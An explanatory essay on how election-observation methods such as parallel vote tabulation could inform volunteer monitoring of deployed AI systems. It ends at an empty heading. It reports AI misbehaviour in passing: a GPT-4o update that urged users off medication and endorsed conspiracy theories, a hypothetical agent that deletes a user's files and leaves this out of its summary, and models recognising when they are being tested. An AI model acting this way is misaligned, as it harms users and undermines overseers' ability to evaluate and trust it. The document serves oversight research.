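# Election observation as a model for volunteer monitoring of deployed AI systems

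## What election observers do and what observing deployed AI would mean

Election observation means sending impartial people to watch the voting and counting, then publishing what they saw. The United Nations was already supervising votes in 1948. Ordinary citizens took up the practice in the mid-1980s, when the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL) recruited volunteers to watch elections in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos. According to *Election Observation*, an entry in the ACE Project's online encyclopaedia on running elections, more than four million people in over 100 countries have since observed a vote at home.

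Volunteer election observers monitor an institution that runs the election, keeps the records and may have a reason to falsify them. Anyone who wants to know how AI systems behave in public use has a similar problem, because the companies that run those systems hold most of the evidence. Whether a large network of volunteers could check the companies depends on how much of the election observers' method also works for AI systems.

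### From the ballot to the national total

A voter marks a ballot and puts it in a box at a polling station. When the polls close, the staff count the ballots, usually by hand, and fill in a results form. According to the ACE Project's *Transmitting Voting Station Results*, the form should show how many ballots the station received that morning, how many went unused, how many the staff rejected or set aside as spoiled, how many valid votes each candidate won, and how many people voted. These numbers constrain one another:

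ballots received = valid + rejected + spoiled + unused

Someone who wants to add 100 votes for a candidate therefore has to subtract 100 from another line. Unused ballots are the easy line to reduce, but then the number of voters also has to rise by 100.

The presiding officer and the party representatives sign the results form. The staff post a copy at the station and send the original in a sealed envelope to a local office of the electoral commission, the body that runs the election. Officials add up the stations' results and pass the figures to the regional and national levels, and the commission announces a total.

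Cheating is possible all along this route. Before the election, officials can leave opponents' supporters off the voter register. At the polling station, someone can stuff the ballot box, frighten voters away or credit a vote to the wrong candidate. Brothers, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Process and Results Verification for Transparency*, a guide from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), which trains citizen observers, worry most about what happens after the count. Changing a figure while the results are being added up directly affects the outcome and is very hard to detect. Observers can watch a regional centre all night without knowing whether the form that arrives matches the one that left the polling station, and they have little chance of spotting an error while a computer sums thousands of figures.

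An observer's copy of the figures posted at the station makes the fraud detectable, because figures altered later won't match it. If the ballot box was stuffed, though, the copy is an accurate record of a false result. A mismatch doesn't prove intent either. The ACE Project's *Vote Counting* points out that a wrong count can also come from a genuine mistake.

### Who observes, and how they collect evidence

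Party observers, often called agents, represent a candidate. They have a strong incentive to look closely, but the public can discount complaints from people who want a particular result. International observers come at the host government's invitation. According to ACE Project, their missions range from ten people to more than a hundred, and observers typically spend about 30 minutes in a polling station before driving to the next.

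A citizen observer is a trained, nonpartisan volunteer who watches an election in their own country. Citizen observers cost less per person than foreign observers, so an organisation can field thousands of them. They usually stay in one polling station from opening to count, which matters because only someone who saw the empty ballot box in the morning can vouch for what came out of it at night. They are also more exposed to the local police than foreign observers are. Their claim to be in the room rests on the right to take part in public affairs, whereas a foreign mission needs an invitation.

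The most obvious way for election observers to collect evidence is to visit every polling station, as NAMFREL tried to do with 500,000 volunteers in the Philippine presidential election of 1986. The official commission tried to declare Marcos the winner with 53.6% of the vote, but NAMFREL's tally from most of the stations put his opponent, Corazon Aquino, ahead. Exposing this discrepancy helped to bring Marcos down. However, Brothers and colleagues do not recommend the approach as a source of data, because organisers who must recruit on that scale train people badly and then receive more forms than they can check in time.

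In 1988, Chile voted at 22,000 polling stations on whether General Augusto Pinochet should stay in power. The Committee for Free Elections sent observers to a statistical sample of the stations and correctly forecast his defeat. A parallel vote tabulation (PVT), which NDI has called a PRVT since 2023, is an independent estimate of the result based on observers' records at randomly chosen stations. The sample must be drawn from a complete list of stations, called the sampling frame. If the sample is properly random, its findings hold approximately for all stations, so if 10% of the sampled stations opened late, about 10% of all stations did. In Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, this let one group use 1,500 observers instead of the nearly 500,000 needed for full coverage. Citizen groups have used the method in nearly 170 elections, most often confirming the official result.

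Organisers can also invite reports from anyone instead of recruiting observers, which is called open or crowdsourced reporting. It is cheap and can reveal problems in places where organisers would not have posted an observer. But nobody knows how many other people saw the same problem and didn't report it, or saw nothing wrong and had no reason to write. Fifty reports from one city may therefore mean that there was more fraud there, or only that more people there had heard of the hotline.

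### What a deployed AI system is, and who can see it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or generating images. A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the instructions, tools and filters around it. The provider is the company that runs the system and holds its usage records.

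The surrounding parts matter because a provider can change any of them. It can leave the model alone and rewrite the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, so the same question may get a different answer the next day. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model itself, changes to the system around it (hidden instructions, filters, tools, the routing of requests between models) and differences at the surface, such as between a company's chatbot and the version it sells to software developers. They call such a change a silent update when the provider doesn't disclose it. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system in service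 is the one described in the safety documents.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so the tests providers run before release could miss a dangerous capability. This is the basic reason to observe AI systems after deployment.

An AI system's provider has by far the best view of how it behaves. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a company can monitor the user's inputs, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning some systems write out before answering, and the outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio that groups conversations by theme so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that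 could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe type, which could leave the user with a badly distorted picture of reality, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a person who has twenty conversations a week would meet one about once a year at most, and might well not recognise it.

Even this view is incomplete. Privacy restrictions confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, and they often could not see what users went on to do. Anthropic concedes that the scale and diversity of use make comprehensive safety monitoring very difficult. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and no company holds a log of all that use.

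Outsiders rarely get access to AI companies' usage logs. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each analyse roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies by external researchers of an AI company's own usage data. The samples came from individual subscribers and free users. Anthropic notes in its technical account that they included no conversations from its Team or Enterprise plans or from customers who build Claude into their own software.

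A single user of an AI system sees what he typed, the system's response, and some of the consequences. He normally cannot inspect the hidden instructions or filters, has no sure way to tell which version answered him, and knows nothing about other users' conversations. Similarly, a voter knows how she voted and whether the queue was long, but can infer almost nothing about the national total from that.

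### Three examples of harmful behaviour

Harmful behaviour by a deployed AI system is any reply, action or pattern of decisions that injures its users or other people. The following examples differ mainly in who can notice them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount that the new version encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. All of the harmful output was visible to users, but users can report bad advice only if they recognise it as bad, and those who believe it are in the most danger.

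An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as buying things, sending emails or running code. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space and it deletes the only copy of her accounts without her permission. If the agent's summary doesn't mention the deletion, she may not find out until she notices the missing files weeks later. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers tests in which harmless requests led computer-operating agents to cause harm. With one small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, nearly half of 60 sampled test instructions ended in harm that the evaluation graded as medium or worse. The researchers were trying to provoke such failures, so the figure shows that they can happen but doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

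Some harms can't be detected from a single case. Dai and colleagues use the hypothetical example of a bank whose algorithm turns down financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate. If the bank refuses 30 of every 100 Black applicants and 20 of every 100 white applicants with the same finances, ten of the 30 refusals are excess, but none of the 30 people can tell whether theirs is one of them. The bias shows only when the two rates are compared, so somebody has to collect many cases, including approvals, to detect it.

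Deliberate misuse is harder for volunteers to observe, because a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages is the only user in the conversation and will not volunteer as an observer.

### Four jobs for a monitor

A monitor may be trying to discover an unknown harm, measure how common a known harm is, check a provider's claim, or deter misconduct. People tend not to distinguish these goals, but a method that works well for one can be useless for another.

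Discovery has the lowest data requirements. One well-documented report can be enough to start an investigation, so open reporting suits it, and the GPT-4o episode is a fair example of this working without a formal system. But Dai and colleagues caution that social media favors failures that make good posts. Reports of a dull fault that affects a small group may never spread.

Comparing incident counts requires a denominator, such as miles driven or conversations held. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars, whose operators must report certain crashes to the US road-safety regulator. A company that drives more miles will have more crashes to report, so the counts alone cannot rank the companies by safety. Similarly, if one chatbot draws 300 complaints over 100 million conversations and another draws 30 over one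 million, the second has fewer complaints but ten times the rate (30 per million against 3). Even that comparison assumes that both sets of users are equally ready to complain.

In elections, measurement can be worth doing even when observers can do nothing else. Before Zimbabwe's 2013 vote, the Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network judged the voter register and the campaign so skewed that no count could reflect what people wanted. It declined to estimate the result but still sent observers to a sample of polling stations, and they documented that officials had turned away urban voters on a large scale.

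Observers can check a claim only if it is definite and they have an independent measurement of the same thing. In 2003, Georgia's authorities published figures that put the ruling party first, but a citizen group's parallel vote tabulation (PVT) showed that the opposition had won. An AI provider's safety figures are harder to test this way, partly because the provider can update its system without announcing it and partly because the provider holds the usage totals needed to calculate rates. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence. For example, an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars could compare them with human drivers because it used mileage records from Waymo, which has an interest in the result.

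A check deters a party only if that party knows about it and fears exposure. Brothers and colleagues credit most of a PVT's deterrent effect to the public announcement, before the vote, that someone will verify the result. They also accept that some cheating then moves to the months before election day. An AI provider that expects volunteers to compare their findings might take more care over an update, or only with the products that volunteers use.

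### Which parts of an election have an AI counterpart

| In an election | Nearest equivalent in deployed AI | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Polling station | One conversation, or one task given to an agent | Partly. It is a unit that someone can record, but it is private and nobody posts a copy of what happened. |
| Station list | The provider's logs | No public equivalent. Outsiders can draw a sample from the logs only if the provider lets them. |
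| Official result | The provider's published safety figures | Partly. Most of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish some, but outsiders cannot tie them to the system in service. |
| Election day | None | The system runs all the time, and the provider can change it on any day. |
| Electoral commission | The provider, as keeper of the records | Poorly. A commission is supposed to be neutral between the candidates, whereas the provider is judging its own product. |

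## How a random sample of polling stations checks a national result

A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) needs a complete list of polling stations and a public result at each one. With these, about 1,500 volunteers can check a count of several million votes to within one or two percentage points. The statistics are fairly simple, although an easy mistake makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. Getting a report from nearly every station in the sample is harder.

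### From the station list to the comparison

The Christian Churches Monitoring Group, a coalition of faith-based organisations, ran a PVT for Zambia's presidential election in August 2026. CCMG (2026) started from the electoral commission's list of all 13,529 polling stations. Such a list has to name individual stations rather than buildings, since one school may house several stations, each with its own ballot box and results form. Organisers also need the list early, because they can't finish recruiting until they know which stations are in the sample.

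The next step is to stratify the list, which means sorting it into groups before drawing the sample. Without this step, the draw could by chance take too many stations from one party's home region. For its previous PVT, CCMG (2021) stratified by province, district and constituency, so that each area's share of the sample matched its share of the country. In 2026 Eastern province had 12.5% of all stations and 188 of the 1,500 in the sample, also 12.5%.

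Organisers can draw the sample with software or by hand. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, a chapter of its older handbook, describes a draw by hand in Peru in 2001. The country had 90,780 stations and the sample needed 1,020, or one in every 89. The organisers put the list of stations in random order, numbered slips of paper from 1 to 89 and drew one from a hat. They drew 54, so they took the 54th station on the list, then the 143rd, and so on. *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), a guide from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body, recommends taking every Nth station within each electoral district, which also stratifies the sample by district.

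Once the sample is drawn, it is fixed. Someone will usually want to replace a station that is hard to reach with one in town, but people in remote areas may vote differently. Brothers and colleagues don't allow organisers to substitute stations or to redraw the sample until they get a convenient one.

Organisers also keep the chosen stations secret until election day. A party that knew the list could behave well at those 1,500 stations and cheat at the others, or it could frighten the observers away. Once the observers arrive, their locations are no longer secret, but there is little time left to reorganise a national fraud. If local officials then stuff ballot boxes only where they see no observer, the official total will still differ from the estimate. But observers can't tell from the PVT alone whether this happened or someone altered the figures later.

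CCMG's observers arrived at 05:30 and stayed until the staff had counted the ballots and posted the result. The observers watched the count, copied down the station's official figures, and answered a set of questions about how the day had gone. They did not count ballots or ask anyone how they had voted.

Observers now mostly report by text message. NDI's *Collecting and Analyzing Quick Count/PVT Data* describes an older system in which each observer phoned in the same data three times, to the data centre, a regional coordinator and a back-up telephone in the capital. If the first call failed, staff could recover the figures from the other two. Reports from the capital arrive first because the phones work better there, so an early total favours candidates who are popular in the capital. As much as 65% of the expected data may arrive within two and a half hours of the polls closing. Journalists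 are by then asking the organisers for the total, which looks nearly final but may be badly wrong.

To estimate a candidate's share of the vote, analysts divide the candidate's votes at all the sampled stations by all valid votes at those stations. They then calculate a margin of error and add it to and subtract it from the estimate to get a range. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 19 in 20 samples drawn this way would give a range that contains the true share.

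Finally, the group compares the range with the official result. CCMG estimated that President Hakainde Hichilema had won 56.0% of the vote, give or take 1.7 points, so the official figure should have fallen between 54.3% and 57.7%. The commission announced 60.5%. Official turnout was also above the estimated range, at 57.23% against an estimate of 53.5%, give or take 0.6 points. Both discrepancies are consistent with votes having been added for Hichilema, which would raise turnout as well as his share.

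CCMG traced the problem to 30 of Zambia's 226 constituencies. In Solwezi North the commission reported a turnout of 93%, while the PVT had estimated 46%. These local estimates are rough, because a national sample of 1,500 contains only six or seven stations per constituency. Better evidence came from four constituencies where observers obtained the tally centre's record of each station's result. The records covered 24 stations in the sample. Every figure matched the polling station's result at 13 of them. Hichilema's party had more votes at the tally centre than at the polling station in ten cases, by 178 on average. At one primary school the party's 186 votes had become 486, while every other number stayed the same. Hichilema had more than half the vote on either set of figures, so the winner did not change.

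### Why a bigger country does not need a bigger sample

It seems natural that a country with 500,000 polling stations would need many more observers than one with 12,000. The samples that Brothers and colleagues list don't follow that pattern:

| Election | Polling stations | Stations in the sample | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro 2020 | about 1,250 | about 270 | 22% |
| Serbia 2020 | about 8,250 | about 500 | 6% |
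| Tunisia 2019 | about 13,500 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| Nigeria 2019 | about 120,000 | about 1,500 | 1.3% |
| Indonesia 2004 | about 500,000 | about 1,500 | 0.3% |

To see why this works, take a yes-or-no question about stations, such as whether they opened late. For a simple random sample of n stations, if the true share is p, the margin of error is

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The margin is widest when p is one half, and 1,500 stations then give about 2.5 points. The number of stations in the country doesn't appear in the formula. It enters only through a correction for drawing from a finite list, which multiplies the margin by √(1 − n/N), where N is the total number of stations. For Indonesia the correction changes almost nothing. For Zambia in 2021, with 12,152 stations, it reduces the margin from 2.5 points to 2.4.

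Because of the square root, halving the margin of error takes four times as many stations, and each one needs an observer who has to be recruited, trained and supervised. Most PVTs therefore use between 500 and 1,500 stations. The sample also has to be big enough for the public to take it seriously, as Brothers and colleagues admit.

In a constituency with only about 150 stations, observers do better to cover them all than to sample. Checking a parliamentary election with hundreds of constituencies would take a separate sample for each race, which hardly any group can afford. PVTs therefore work best for presidential elections, referendums and other contests in which the whole country votes on one question.

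### Peru's sample, and why its margin was too small

NDI's older handbook uses Peru to show how organisers choose a sample size. It first works out how many voters the sample must contain:

n = P(1 − P) / [E²/z² + P(1 − P)/N]

P is a candidate's expected share of the vote. The organisers expected a close race and set it at 0.5, which is also the most cautious choice. E is the margin of error they wanted, 0.32 percentage points, or 0.0032. N is the number of eligible voters, 14,570,774. They chose 99% confidence, for which z is 2.58.

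The handbook gives a sample size of 163,185 voters. Using z = 2.58 gives about 160,700, so someone probably rounded z to about 2.6. The difference is harmless, at only about 15 polling stations. The formula also confirms that the size of the country matters little. Even if Peru had had infinitely many voters, the sample would have needed only about 1,800 more voters, or 11 more stations.

Peru had about 160 voters per station. Dividing 163,185 by 160 gives 1,020 stations, which is the sample the organisers drew.

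But the formula assumes that each of the 163,185 voters was drawn independently, whereas the organisers drew 1,020 stations and included everyone registered at each. People who vote at the same station live near one another, and they often have similar incomes, speak the same language and support the same party. If the first 100 ballots at a village station include 90 for one candidate, the next 60 ballots won't add much information.

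This likeness is called clustering. The usual way to allow for it is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of voters per station, and r measures how alike their votes are. The value of r is 0 if people at the same station vote no more alike than any other voters, and 1 if everyone at a station votes the same way.

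If r is only 0.05, the design effect with 160 voters per station is 1 + 159 × 0.05 = 8.95. This multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 8.95, about 3, so Peru's rises from 0.32 points to 0.96. The 163,185 voters provide as much information as about 18,200 sampled independently. To get back to 0.32 points, the organisers would have needed roughly nine times as many stations.

NDI was aware of part of the problem. Its handbook says the true margin of error lies somewhere between the one calculated from the number of voters and the one calculated from the number of stations. For Peru, those are 0.32 and 4.0 percentage points, too wide a range to plan with.

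Clustering also makes additional stations much more useful than additional votes from the same stations, which help very little. The handbook warns that if turnout is 70%, the sample contains only 114,240 votes. If votes were independent, this would widen the margin from 0.32 to 0.38 points. With r at 0.05, the margin widens only from 0.96 to 0.98 points. The same is true of any records that come in groups. For example, 160 conversations from one chatbot user would usually reveal less about a system than one conversation from each of 160 users.

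### What margins real counts achieve

In Zambia in 2021, CCMG sampled 1,500 polling stations and estimated the vote share of Hichilema, then the challenger, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. In Georgia, a statement by the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED) gave a margin of error of 0.8 points for the 2018 presidential runoff, with data from 99.9% of its observers. Yet the Georgian sample was much smaller. ISFED's *Election Day Final PVT Results* (2018) reports 800 observers at polling stations in the first round.

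The difference comes from clustering. If votes were independent, both margins would have been under 0.2 points. The published margins imply an r of about 0.3 for Zambia and about 0.05 for Georgia. The Georgian estimate uses the count of votes and stations in Civil.ge's *98% Counted* (2018) and assumes that the runoff sample also had 800 stations. Both estimates are rough and ignore any gain from stratifying, but the gap between them is large. Zambian stations differed from one another far more than Georgian ones did, so each additional station was less informative about the country. With Zambia's r, Peru's margin would have been about 2.2 points.

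Brothers and colleagues make the same comparison between Ghana in 2012 and Kenya in 2013. In Ghana, the leading candidate's share varied relatively little from station to station, and the margin of error was 1.33 points. In polarised Kenya, candidates tended to get either about 95% or about 5% of a station's votes, and the margin of error was 2.68 points.

Nobody knows before election day how much the stations will differ. Analysts therefore calculate the final margin from the reports themselves. In its standard form, the calculation is

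margin = (z / m̄) × √[ Σ(aᵢ − p·mᵢ)² / (k(k − 1)) ]

For station i, aᵢ is the candidate's votes and mᵢ is all valid votes. The sample has k stations with an average of m̄ valid votes each, and p is the candidate's share of the vote across the whole sample. The term in brackets, aᵢ − p·mᵢ, is how many more or fewer votes the candidate won at that station than his overall share would predict. If every station matched the overall share, the margin would be zero.

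WFD therefore advises groups not to rely much on a target margin of error set in advance. This seems right. The older NDI handbook says groups typically plan for a margin of half a percentage point at 99% confidence, but the counts above all had much wider margins, even at 95%.

### Why missing stations do more damage than a small sample

The completion rate is the share of sampled stations from which usable data arrive. According to the older NDI handbook, the rate was about 75% within three hours for groups running their first count, and no large national count had ever collected data from every station. Mobile phones, rehearsals and samples of a manageable size have since raised the rate. Brothers and colleagues list more than 20 countries where groups achieved over 98% between 2015 and 2021, including Myanmar, Uganda and Azerbaijan.

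Losing a quarter of the stations at random would only widen a margin of error of 1.4 points to about 1.6. But the stations that fail to report aren't a random subset, because they tend to be remote or in places where somebody doesn't want an observer.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,500 sampled stations are rural and 500 are urban, all the same size, and a candidate has 60% of the rural vote and 40% of the urban vote. Her true share is 53.3%. If a quarter of the sample is missing and all the missing stations are rural, the estimate drops to 51.1%. That error is larger than the margin of error, which doesn't account for the missing stations. A sample ten times as large would be wrong by the same amount if the same proportion of rural stations were missing.

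To make up for missing reports, the older handbook advised starting with more stations than necessary and placing at least half of the extra ones in rural areas. It suggested adding 20% if a group expected 80% of stations to report. That isn't quite enough, because a group that needs reports from 1,020 stations would have to start with 1,275, or 25% more. Extra stations restore the sample's size, but the stations that failed to report are still missing from it.

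Analysts can also correct for missing stations by weighting. In the example above, only 625 of 1,000 rural stations reported, so an analyst could give each of them a weight of 1.6, and the estimate would return to 53.3%. This works because the missing rural stations have results like those of the rural stations that reported. In a real election the analyst has to assume this or infer it from past results. Brothers and colleagues object that distrust of official data is often the reason for running a PVT, and that the stakes are too high for assumptions. The older NDI handbook allowed some weighting, so NDI has become stricter.

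Weighting is also unreliable when observers are forced out of stations. In Zambia, according to CCMG, supporters of the governing party chased observers and party agents away from two stations in Kalomo Central constituency before the count. A weighted estimate would assume that stations like these resemble neighbouring ones where observers were able to stay, but the intimidation is a strong reason to doubt that.

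When nearly all the data is in, analysts can work out the worst case without assuming how the missing stations voted. CCMG received results from 1,491 of its 1,500 stations. If the other nine were of average size and Hichilema had won every vote there, or none, the estimate of his share would have moved by less than 0.4 points, too little to explain the 4.5-point gap. At 75% completion, the range is too wide to be useful, because a candidate with 53% at the stations that reported could have anything from 40% to 65% overall.

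### When observers should not estimate the result

A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) starts from the figures that officials post at each station, so no sample can correct for stuffed ballot boxes. Brothers and colleagues therefore have the group assess how voting and counting were conducted before it looks at the votes. They describe three scenarios.

When voting, counting and adding up all go properly, the official figures fall inside the ranges the group calculates for turnout and each candidate's share, and the parallel vote tabulation supports them. This happened in Zambia in 2021, when the range for Hichilema was 57.7% to 60.5% and his official share was 59.4%.

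If voting or counting was corrupt on a large scale, the group reports what its observers saw and does not estimate the result. An estimate would probably agree with the official figures, since both would come from the same false station results, and the government could then present the match as proof of an honest election.

If the stations worked properly but someone changed the figures afterwards, the official result falls outside the range estimated from the sample, and the estimate can suggest what the true result was. Zambia in 2026 fits this case, because observers found that officials had generally followed procedures at the stations.

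Analysts have to judge whether voting was too corrupt to allow an estimate. Some stations always open late or run out of ink, so analysts look at where such problems are concentrated and whom they hurt. They can do this because the observers' answers and the vote figures come from the same stations. Ordinary error is the likely cause if the stations that turned voters away are spread around the country, but if they are mostly in opposition strongholds and the race is close, the problem may have changed the outcome.

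A group can also decide in advance not to check the result. In a sample-based observation, volunteers go to a random sample of stations and report on voting and counting, but don't send in the vote totals. Zimbabwe's observers did this in 2013. It is easier than a PVT because its findings can be less precise. It rarely matters whether 92% or 93% of stations opened on time, whereas one percentage point can decide whether a candidate avoids a runoff. The method also suits parliamentary elections with many separate races, and countries where officials move the ballots elsewhere before counting them.

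Withholding an estimate after collecting the data is more awkward. After Georgia's parliamentary election in October 2024, ISFED's *Summary Statement on Georgia's Parliamentary Election on October 26, 2024* (2024) reported that the group's PVT was consistent with the official results, but that the results could not be seen as reflecting what voters wanted because of violations before and during election day. 1TV's *ISFED decided not to publish PVT data* (2024) reported that the group was withholding its figures for the first time in its history. The speaker of parliament promptly accused the group of "concealing" them, according to Agenda.ge's *Parliament Speaker urges ISFED NGO to release full results*.

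The two guides give conflicting advice. WFD holds that a group should publish any credible PVT, since hiding it breeds mistrust, while Brothers and colleagues worry more about lending credibility to a flawed election. ISFED partly ran into both problems, because it conceded that the numbers matched and still looked as if it had something to hide. Zimbabwe's observers avoided this by making their decision before the vote, when nobody could accuse them of basing it on whether they liked the result.

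### Small discrepancies and close races

CCMG's 2021 statement says that an official result outside the PVT's range "has been manipulated". That is too strong, because at 95% confidence about one honest result in 20 will fall outside its range by chance. A PVT usually compares several numbers at once, which makes it more likely that at least one will.

In the first round of Georgia's 2018 presidential election, the PVT range for Salome Zurabishvili was 36.7% to 38.5%, according to Civil.ge's report *ISFED*. Her official share was 38.64%, according to the OSCE's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2018). This is just outside the range, but a 99% confidence range would have included it, so chance is a good explanation for the difference. Chance is a much weaker explanation for Zambia's 2026 result, where Hichilema's official share was more than five standard errors from the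 estimate and official turnout was about twelve standard errors from its estimate.

The same Georgian election was also too close for the PVT to rank the leaders. The PVT's range for Zurabishvili's rival, Grigol Vashadze, was 37.5% to 39.5%, which overlapped with hers. His estimate was slightly higher, but she came first in the official count, and both went through to the runoff. In Kenya's 2022 presidential election, observers could confirm that the official figures were consistent with their sample, but could not determine who had won or whether anyone had passed the 50% needed to avoid a second round. Fraud of half a percentage point could decide an election that close and still fall within the sample's margin of error.

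A PVT also doesn't cover what happens away from the polling stations. The count inside may be flawless even if the authorities have barred the main opposition candidate or armed men are turning voters back at a roadblock. Other observers have to watch for such problems in the months before the vote and in the streets on election day.

A discrepancy doesn't show who caused it, and it has no legal force of its own. WFD notes that it may lead to a recount, an audit or a court case. All three need records from individual stations, and a sample includes only some of those records. CCMG therefore asked Zambia's electoral commission to publish the tally records for all 226 constituencies and an image of the results form from each of the 13,529 polling stations.

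## Sampling AI conversations and agent actions

To run a parallel vote tabulation (PVT) on a chatbot, observers would need a complete list of its conversations, a random sample from that list, an accurate record of each sampled conversation, and a published figure to compare with the result. Volunteers can supply records of their own conversations, but only the provider has the complete list, and providers publish few figures. Serious harms may also be so rare that even a perfect sample of 200,000 conversations would contain only one or two.

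### What to count

Election observers sample polling stations and include every vote cast at them. The closest equivalent for AI systems is to sample users and include all their conversations. Observers could instead sample single conversations, or single tasks given to an agent, and their results depend heavily on which they choose.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week. The gap, in percentage points, can be wider for common problems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in five health conversations was rated high-risk, but 52% to 62% of users, depending on the country,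 had received at least one high-risk reply.

Some harms are visible only in a user's whole history. Advice to fast, for example, is safe for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder a month ago. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model rate each reply twice, first on its own and then alongside a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. Adding the profile raised the share of replies rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points.

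For agents, the sensible unit to sample is the whole task. One task can involve hundreds of steps that read or change something outside the conversation, according to the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The chat may look fine even when the agent has damaged files. A useful record therefore includes the agent's actions and the state of the files before and after the task, as well as the chat.

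### Who holds the list

| Sampling frame | Who controls it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | The provider | Use of rival systems, and whatever the provider filters out before the analysis |
| Volunteer panel | The organisers who recruit it | People who refuse or never hear of it, and conversations that members delete or hide |
| Test accounts | The observers | Real users, because the observers decide what to ask |
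| Public chat collections | The researchers who publish them | Everyone who did not opt in, and usually the newest systems |

Even providers' own studies use only part of their logs. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents, traffic from outside software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI train on their data. For a separate study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed logged-out users, under-18s and banned or deleted accounts, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. There may be good privacy reasons for these exclusions, but one would expect to find problems among teenagers and banned users.

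One company's log also doesn't cover everything a person does with AI. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and found that 76.5% of them used another AI service more than once a month.

Observers control their test accounts, so they can ask the same question every morning and may catch an unannounced update. But their results don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because ordinary users didn't write the questions. AI models can also recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests from a mixture of transcripts. It identified at least 98.9% of the standard safety and capability tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. When the researchers replayed the openings of real conversations, GPT-5.2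 labelled the resulting transcripts as tests about as often as it did real conversations. Testers would therefore do better to use real users' prompts than to write their own.

Public collections are one source of such prompts. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users had to consent twice and that heavy users dominate the collection. WildChat may also miss long relationships with a chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compared it with the donated histories of 300 ChatGPT users, whose conversations spanned 16.6 hours on average, versus 0.2 hours in WildChat. ShareChat collects conversations that people shared publicly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined a release containing 129,584 of them, but people presumably share the conversations they find funny or alarming,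 so ShareChat can't be used to estimate rates either.

### How many conversations a rare harm requires

ChatGPT alone was handling about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to figures in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At that volume, even a harm that occurred in one message in 100,000 would have happened 180,000 times a week.

If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance that n independent conversations contain no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

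n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the required sample is about 300,000 conversations. Election observers can estimate a candidate's share of the vote from 1,500 polling stations because every station has votes to count. Nearly every AI conversation is uneventful, and the precision of an estimate depends on the number of harmful ones in the sample.

A volunteer panel of 10,000 people who each have 20 conversations a week would produce 200,000 conversations. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the organisers would expect to see two a week, and in about one week in seven they would see none. If they do see two, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from roughly 0.2 to 7, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 830,000 to one in 28,000. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 harmful conversations. Collecting that many would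 take 48 weeks, and the provider would probably have changed the system several times by then.

A harm that nobody has thought of is harder to find, since one odd conversation rarely stands out. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect a new type of misbehaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples of it. They also wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types. Under that assumption, each type would have to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average in their sample of roughly 700,000 conversations, or once in every 35,000. By the same standard, finding a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would require two million conversations, or ten weeks of the panel's use.

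### Two real cases among 2,000 false alarms

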